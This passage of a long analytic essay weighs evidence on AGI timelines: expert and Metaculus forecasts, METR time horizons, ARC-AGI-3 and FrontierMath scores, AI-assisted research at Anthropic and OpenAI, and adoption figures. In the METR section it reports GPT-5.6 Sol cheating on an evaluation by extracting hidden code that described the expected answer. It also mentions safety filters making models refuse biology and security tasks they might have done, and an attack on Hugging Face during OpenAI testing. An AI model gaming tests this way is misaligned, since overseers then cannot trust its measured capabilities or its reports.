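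It is easy to drop the "if" and report that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives a better idea of their view:

- chance of AGI by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
- chance of AGI by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- chance of AGI by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

The chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably around 2057. This estimate is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

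On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of them must think that AI could transform the world without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

Forecasters on Metaculus give earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (roughly 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (roughly 1,900). In 2020, the site's estimate for AGI was around 2070. RAND's review points out that a forecasting site needs checkable criteria, which usually means a narrower milestone than people have in mind when they say AGI, and narrower milestones are easier to reach.

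The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and then improves very quickly. The project's later model forecasts when AI systems will match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that other forecasters also moved to later dates that year, but everyone it tracks who revised an estimate between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

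| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | July 2026 | A system meets a limited set of criteria | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Late 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | July 2026 | A system meets broader criteria, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
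| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

### How one forecaster could give five dates

Imagine a forecaster called Maria, who has a single, settled view of how AI will develop. She expects a system to pass a fixed list of tests in 2028, and AI to do most office work as well as an ordinary professional in 2033. She thinks AI won't outperform nine in ten professionals in *every* office occupation until 2042, because a few, such as diplomacy, will take longer. She also expects experts to argue for three years before most of them agree that this has happened, so she would answer 2045 to a survey that asks when they will agree.

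Maria thinks there is a 20% chance that none of this happens before 2100, but her answer of 2045 assumes that it does. If the survey dropped that assumption and asked for the year by which agreement was as likely as not, she would have to choose a later one, perhaps 2050. A journalist who found all five of her answers might write that expert opinion ranged over more than two decades, although Maria had never changed her mind.

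Real disagreement remains after allowing for all this. AI Impacts asked about every task, including plumbing and surgery, while the FRI asked only about non-physical work. The AI Impacts target therefore looks harder, yet its respondents gave a date eight years earlier. The FRI's question was also conditional, and without the condition its date would be later still, which would widen the gap. Waiting for a panel to agree may account for a few years of the difference, but the two groups probably also hold different opinions.

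Forum critics have objected to the institute asking panellists what other panellists will say. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) discusses an earlier question, which asked panellists how many of them would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. It argues that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so respondents who expected much less had no suitable option. The 2026 AGI question doesn't have that fault, but it also depends on other people's opinions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* acknowledges that such questions may have an advantage, because people can be more candid when asked what others think.

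### Who answers, and when

According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the organisers of the first AI Impacts survey worried that people with strong opinions would be more willing to reply, so they kept the questionnaire to 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. They also collected demographic data on a sample of people who hadn't replied, to compare with respondents. Such a comparison can reveal a shortage of, say, senior researchers, but not a shortage of people who ignore the survey because they don't take AGI seriously. This limitation matters more now that the response rate has fallen, to 10% in 2024, half that of 2016.

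People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts used to find respondents. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies. A survey with more company staff would therefore probably produce an earlier date, though not necessarily a more accurate one, since company staff have seen unreleased models but also own shares in their employers or work beside colleagues who do.

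A simpler problem is that some forecasts are already old when they are published or repeated. AI Impacts published a forecast of 2042 in September 2026, but respondents had given their answers 21 months earlier, before GPT-5 and the attack on Hugging Face. In November 2026, Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* still reported that researchers expected machines to surpass people in 2047, a result from October 2023.

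The Cybernews survey is recent but had only 103 respondents. Of these, 66% thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away, a figure that would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points even if Cybernews had picked the respondents at random. The survey also defined AGI much more loosely than AI Impacts did, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the respondents who say AGI already exists as a sign that researchers still disagree about what the term means.

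### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, since AGI on the stricter definitions hasn't arrived. The RAND review cites an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. Some researchers have also noticed that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. The latest AI Impacts date was 18 years away when respondents gave it, so it may partly reflect that habit. But the 2016 date was 45 years away, so habit alone can't explain the change between the two.

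Forecasters have lately been too cautious on smaller questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about a long list of future events, including whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students. AI did so in July 2025. FRI (2025) reported in a social media post that superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

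Its 2026 panel made a similar mistake. The institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Most of the progress that experts expected over eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

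In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The Riemann proof behind November's alarm may soon provide another test of expert forecasts. If it holds up, AI will have reached this milestone 14 years before 2040.

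These misses are a good reason to move AGI forecasts somewhat earlier, but nobody knows by how much. A forecaster may underestimate how fast test scores rise and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Kokotajlo first estimated 2027, but before that year arrived, he pushed his estimate back by about three years.

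Forecasts based on computing power avoid some of the problems of surveys, but they have their own. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. It originally gave a median of about 2050, and later analyses that put newer data into such models arrived at about 2030. The basic calculation is short:

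years still needed = log(required compute ÷ present compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several powers of ten. Suppose two researchers disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how much compute AGI requires. If compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, roughly its recent pace, their forecasts of when AGI arrives differ by only about four years. If growth slows to 40% a year, the gap is about 20 years. Both researchers also have to assume that enough compute would produce AGI at all, which most respondents to the AAAI's survey doubted.

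RAND's review rates the common signals by how consistent and independent they are. It gives "High" to the growth of computing power and investment and to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, but "Low" to specific dates. The low rating seems right, but the high one for the movement of forecasts is too generous. The review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. When researchers, Metaculus users and modellers all shift to earlier dates after the same product launch, they may be reacting to the same evidence, so their forecasts shouldn't be counted as three independent signals.

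The review also needs to be read with some care, because language models wrote most of the first draft. Its human authors report that they had to correct invented citations and overconfident claims. The review came out before AI Impacts published the 2042 result, so its "most recent" large survey is the one from 2023.

### What a government can infer

For a government in December 2026, "near-term" means by the end of 2031. The median expert's answers imply less than a 20% chance of AGI by then under the institute's demanding definition, and reach 20% only in 2039. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at a little under 50% on the site's stronger question, which uses a looser definition than the institute's. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do everything better and more cheaply than humans by 2027.

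None of these figures supports an official's claim that "we expect" AGI within a year or two. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims of imminent superintelligence. But the figures support Jon Lindsay's estimate of approximately zero only under a definition so strict that few forecasters use it.

Salvaggio's headline was therefore roughly right in March 2025, though the AAAI survey was the wrong evidence for it. He could have cited the AI Impacts date of 2047 instead, but he would also have had to mention the 10% chance by 2027 and that the date had moved about 13 years earlier from one survey round to the next. Two days after his essay appeared, 80,000 Hours published a review of five groups of forecasters. All five had moved their estimates earlier, but 80,000 Hours concluded that no group was reliable enough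 to rule AGI before 2030 in or out.

If a minister asks which year AGI will arrive, an adviser should probably not name one. She could say that AI able to outperform nine in ten professionals in every office job has perhaps a 20% chance of arriving before 2040, that weaker versions have roughly a 50% chance of arriving by the early 2030s, and that both figures could change a lot within a year. If the minister's plan works only if AGI arrives by 2030, or only if it doesn't, the forecasts don't justify approving it.

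## What tests, research automation and adoption show

A minister who distrusts forecasts can look at what AI systems already do. The main evidence comes from test scores, AI companies' use of AI in their own research, and the number of ordinary businesses that use it. In 2026 the best models mastered some of the hardest tests, but most American firms still didn't use AI.

### Time horizons

The most widely shared measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR researchers proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because ordinary test scores were hard to interpret in practice. For example, knowing that a model scored 80% in programming isn't enough to work out which jobs it could do.

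METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has this general form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The steepness b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because P(t) is 0.5 when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the time at which P(t) is 0.8, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

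A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though many readers think it means an agent works alone for that long. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks and doesn't apply to each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many employers would care more about a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take far more tasks, and very short ones.

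In METR's figures, the 50% horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks in its original suite took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and testers can't locate the point where a model starts to fail without enough tasks on both sides of it. If two models both complete the longest tasks, testers can't tell which is more capable.

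The shorter horizons are uncertain too. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent estimates by a smaller amount. But the horizon has grown more than a hundredfold since GPT-4, so corrections of this size don't cast doubt on the trend.

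Cheating is a harder problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs that involved cheating. Finding hidden code takes skill, but it doesn't produce the working program an employer wants.

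Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. METR rejects that inference. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and security, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also times people who are new to each task, so an eight-hour task may take much less time for someone who already knows the project. In other fields, METR found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several powers of ten. AI could therefore have a long horizon in software but a horizon of minutes in another occupation, whereas AGI would require long horizons in nearly all occupations.

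### Puzzles and mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing generality, because it gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026 and found that people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best AI model scored 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra, when it got the higher score, also needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, on average. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI.

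The two set-ups differ in the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle. Context management controls what information from earlier moves the model can still use. A student allowed to take notes during an exam will usually outscore an equally able student who isn't. A test score measures the model and its harness together, so the 37-point gap doesn't show that the model itself was more capable in one run.

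A company that buys Astra also gets OpenAI's software, so the higher score is closer to what it would see on such puzzles. Comparing rival developers or measuring progress since March requires the standard harness. Even with that harness, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is very large. Whether the notes count towards general intelligence is the old disagreement between Morris and Hendrycks about workarounds. One test could be whether the same context management also helps with long tasks unrelated to puzzles.

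The foundation says that mastering its test doesn't prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and deterministic, meaning the same move in the same position always has the same result. In diplomacy, by contrast, the same offer can get different answers.

Scores rose similarly on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%). It then solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish the best models.

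The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and revised the set in between. But most of the rise must be real, because even if errors were equally common in Tier 4 and every error made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect solver would have scored about 58% on the old version.

### Work that a program can't mark

FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check, and METR's older tasks and the ARC puzzles also have automatic scoring. Automatic scoring is useful for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A developer can run millions of attempts if a program decides which ones succeeded. It is harder to train a model this way to choose research topics, because it may take two years to find out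 whether a choice was good.

Models might therefore improve quickly at tasks a program can mark and much more slowly at everything else. METR looked for this difference in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially. But METR's staff saw no use in any of the new AI evaluations that models designed, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

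Two tasks are enough to show that the gap exists, but not whether it is closing. Narayanan and Kapoor had described the gap more generally in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the work that makes somebody a professional. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, which rewards memorized legal knowledge. Lawyers also have to choose a strategy for a case, and two good lawyers may choose differently, so there is no single correct answer for a program to give.

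Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published *GDPx*, an attempt to test longer professional work, for the research firm SemiAnalysis on 2 November. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance, biology and law, and the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that agents had up to eight hours for each task, and that in finance they had to find what they needed among thousands of files. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first, Astra came third with 9.6%, and every model scored zero in law.

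The 12% score is weaker evidence against near-term AGI than it may appear. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects AI to earn the most and left out others, such as government and insurance, so the score isn't an estimate of how much office work AI can do. Safety filters also lowered some scores by making models refuse biology and cybersecurity tasks that they might have been able to do. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, which gives them some reason to prefer tests that models fail. In March, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was far below 12%.

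The result in law is still informative when compared with OpenAI's own. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that, in a test of legal assignments, its November model passed at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Each assignment comes with a detailed brief. Writing such briefs is a good part of a senior lawyer's job, so a model could do well on the test and still need a senior lawyer to write them.

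### How much AI research AI does

AI research is especially important to this debate because automating it could lead to recursive self-improvement. The research includes both tasks that a program can score, such as making code run faster, and tasks that require judgement.

The companies' simplest measures are the least convincing. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The measure ignores quality, so replacing 50 good lines with 400 bad ones would also raise the count.

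According to a chart Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. Narayanan praised the company for sharing the chart but objected to how people interpreted it. He argued that delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that even an automated process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He added that the highest level on the chart, full autonomy, was still at zero.

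OpenAI published more detailed figures in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update to its September report of the same name. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
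|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, which would raise the rate, or they may trust newer agents with harder tasks, which would lower it.

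In a small poll of OpenAI's researchers, 27 of 28 preferred their newest internal model to a mid-career engineer working with a model from 2024. But they credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex, and one said Codex had supplied key insights. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

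Kirgis and colleagues tested the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. This is good evidence that engineering and research are different skills, though two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. Narayanan, whose group did the study, relies little on it when he argues about the future, because AI could overcome these limitations soon.

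### METR inside Anthropic

Until November the public had little independent evidence about whether any of this made AI progress faster. In May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey to assess the risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge their own speed. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten working days of access and five tasks, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

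Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks investigating at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

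METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a best guess of about 80%. The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more. AI contributed mostly by assisting people rather than working alone.

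Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding the company up, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also depends on Anthropic's permission for access. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for now, although it helps that some at METR hadn't expected the acceleration, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

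Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. If it were right, why did progress only double? People may simply have exaggerated. But the two numbers can also fit together if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

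overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / 12)

The overall speed-up is 2 when p is about 0.55. If AI did that 55% instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.2, because the other 45% would take as long as before. In this example, further acceleration depends much less on faster coding than on whether AI learns to do the remaining work, which may include waiting for experiments and deciding which results to believe.

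### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI could double the rate of progress once without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Suppose each generation of AI makes research s times as fast, but the next generation needs d times as much research because the easy discoveries are gone. Each generation then takes d/s times as long as the one before, so the process keeps accelerating only if s is greater than d.

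If s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, generations take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and an endless series of them fits into five years. This is the basic idea of an intelligence explosion, though in practice something would interrupt it, such as a shortage of chips. If s is still 1.5 but d is 1.8, generations take 12 months, then 14.4, then 17.3, so progress slows down even though AI is helping just as much.

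METR's finding doesn't show which case applies, because Anthropic was also spending much more money. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, had already set out his doubts in September in the essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), and he returned to the subject on 21 November. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam adds that the company was partly catching up with its rivals.

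This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only an acceleration in *training* compute. Anthropic could have spent the extra money on experiments, staff or running its own agents. If so, the agents may have sped up research, but spending would have to keep rising, and investors would have to keep funding it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agent use in October was worth about $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day.

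OpenAI's agents did far more work without an equally obvious jump in progress. Between May and October, agent time per researcher rose about elevenfold. Yet according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the company's version of the capabilities index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own estimate. That is about 17% faster, and the two versions of the index may differ. The comparison isn't decisive, because most of the extra agent work is so recent that its effect may appear only in models that OpenAI hasn't finished.

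Naam's main objection concerns how long a task agents can do reliably. Using the companies' data on real work, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague requests and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google. On METR's chart, as he presents it, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at the same success rate. He expects some difference because a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR times. But he calculates that projections from METR's graph are now 33 times OpenAI's real-work figure, and he says the gap is growing.

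Naam has shown convincingly that METR's hours shouldn't be read as hours of ordinary work. His larger conclusion, that AI isn't close to an explosion, is less well supported. An 80% horizon is a demanding measure for research, where a company can run ten agents and keep the one good result. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which implies a 50% horizon of around two hours. In September Naam read OpenAI's earlier figures as flat, but the November data, which used a revised method and covered a longer period, showed a doubling since March.

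Others reacted far more strongly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had pushed his AGI forecast back to about 2030, now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, is calmer. It distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input into making its next version, from the danger of letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight. Engineers have practised weak recursion for decades by using computers to design better computer chips. The autumn 2026 evidence from both companies shows a strong form of weak recursion, with people still in charge.

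### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think that this whole argument is about the wrong stage. In their account, AI affects the economy only after several steps:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn it into products for particular jobs.
3. People and organisations decide to use the products.
4. Use spreads, and organisations change their structure, habits and rules to fit.

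Each step has its own speed limit. In medicine and other areas where mistakes can do serious harm, the limit is safety. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. A more intelligent model might avoid that mistake, but a hospital would still have to test it slowly on real patients to find out.

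In other areas the limit is how fast organisations change. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines instead of a central steam engine. Much of a company's knowledge is also held by its employees and not written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. And a product can spread widely without people using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

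The figures for 2026 mostly fit this account. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. This is only an illustration, because new technologies often spread faster after a slow start.

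In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of surveyed firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey can't show whether the benefits are taking time to show up in profits, as they did with electricity, or whether many of the projects aren't much use.

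### What would count against "normal technology"

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who came to agree with their thesis after GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. The thesis never depended on models being weak, so Astra's test scores don't refute it. It would be worthless, though, if no result could count against it.

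The original essay contains predictions that could prove wrong. One is that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. According to the essay, chance limits how accurate these forecasts can be, and good human forecasters are already close to that limit. Another prediction is that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading somebody to act against their own interests.

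*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) already challenges the prediction about persuasion. It found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation isn't really an act against one's own interests. That reply is fair because they stated the condition before the study appeared. But AI was still clearly better than trained people at persuading listeners to give up money, and a con artist or a foreign intelligence service might not need much more than that ability.

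Their broader prediction is that the economy won't change suddenly. Narayanan has since gone further, saying that this would hold even if AI did every definable task in most office jobs, because people would still do the necessary work between tasks, which is hard to write down. He points to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code but people are still needed. The prediction would fail if ordinary companies began to run whole departments with hardly anyone filling the gaps, or if AI's share of working hours rose from a few per cent to most of them within two or three years, but the 2026 figures show no sign of either.

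Defenders of short timelines reply that slow adoption doesn't limit what AI can do. A laboratory could have AGI before most firms had adopted AI, just as power stations existed long before most factories ran on electricity. The Census figures are therefore almost no evidence of when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, because they explicitly allow for very fast progress in methods and dispute only its effects.

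A second, more damaging reply is that companies might need to reorganise much less for AGI than factories did for electric motors. Factories had to change because a motor couldn't do a foreman's job. An AI that matched people across most cognitive work could take a job as it is, reading the same emails and attending the same meetings. It would still need time to learn what its colleagues know, and somebody would still have to be liable for its mistakes, but a new employee usually learns a job in months, not decades. The history of electricity is therefore a good guide to AI that falls short of AGI, but a weaker guide to AGI itself.

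AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption. They get the technology first, employ people who like using it, and don't need a regulator's permission to change how they write code. At OpenAI, two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by October. If a feedback loop would start in AI research, slow adoption by hospitals and insurance companies won't prevent it.

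Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment and much less from development. The attack on Hugging Face is a serious counterexample, because it harmed another company during OpenAI's own testing, when no customer had adopted the system.

### Sceptical claims from 2025

Several well-known doubts from 2025 now need revision, while others have held up well.

| Claim in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
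|---|---|
| GPT-5's disappointing release effectively disproved imminent AGI (Krishnan) | Overtaken as an argument: test scores rose faster afterwards, though AGI by the stricter definitions has not arrived |
| AI has only a modest effect on real software engineering (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Overtaken inside the leading AI companies; still unclear for most users of software |
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI (most respondents to the AAAI survey) | Not settled: developers have changed their methods as well as their scale |
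| A good exam score doesn't show that a model can do the job (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Stands, with better evidence than in 2025 |
| Automation of AI research will increase gradually, without a single decisive moment (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Stands so far, but progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated |
| Large economic effects will take decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Consistent with the figures, but 20 months is too short to test it |

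The claims that aged best were about how much follows from a high test score, while those that aged worst were mostly about what models couldn't do or about a slowdown inferred from one release. Sceptics who want to be right in 2027 should probably avoid naming a test that AI will never pass. They could safely point out that agents at OpenAI still failed three quarters of the coding tasks for the systems that run its models in the same autumn that Astra had no FrontierMath problems left to solve.

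## The costs of planning for AGI too early or too late

The critics' third premise is that basing policy on near-term AGI does harm. They say it draws attention away from the damage AI already does, brings AI companies power and favours, and sends governments into a race when they should be helping people use ordinary AI. Defenders of early planning reply that being caught unprepared would do far more harm. If governments have planned too early, some of the damage should be visible by now. But because AGI hasn't arrived, people can only estimate the harm of planning too late from arguments and smaller surprises.

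### Attention to present harms

Before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, objected that the summit centred on "safety", a word people often associate with fears of superintelligence, rather than on privacy, labour or human rights. A *Nature* editorial from the same year, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

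*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested part of this claim. Of the 10,800 participants, most were American and the rest British. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's threats to humanity's survival, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

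Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The frightening headlines had an effect. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier study | Change in the third study |
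|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

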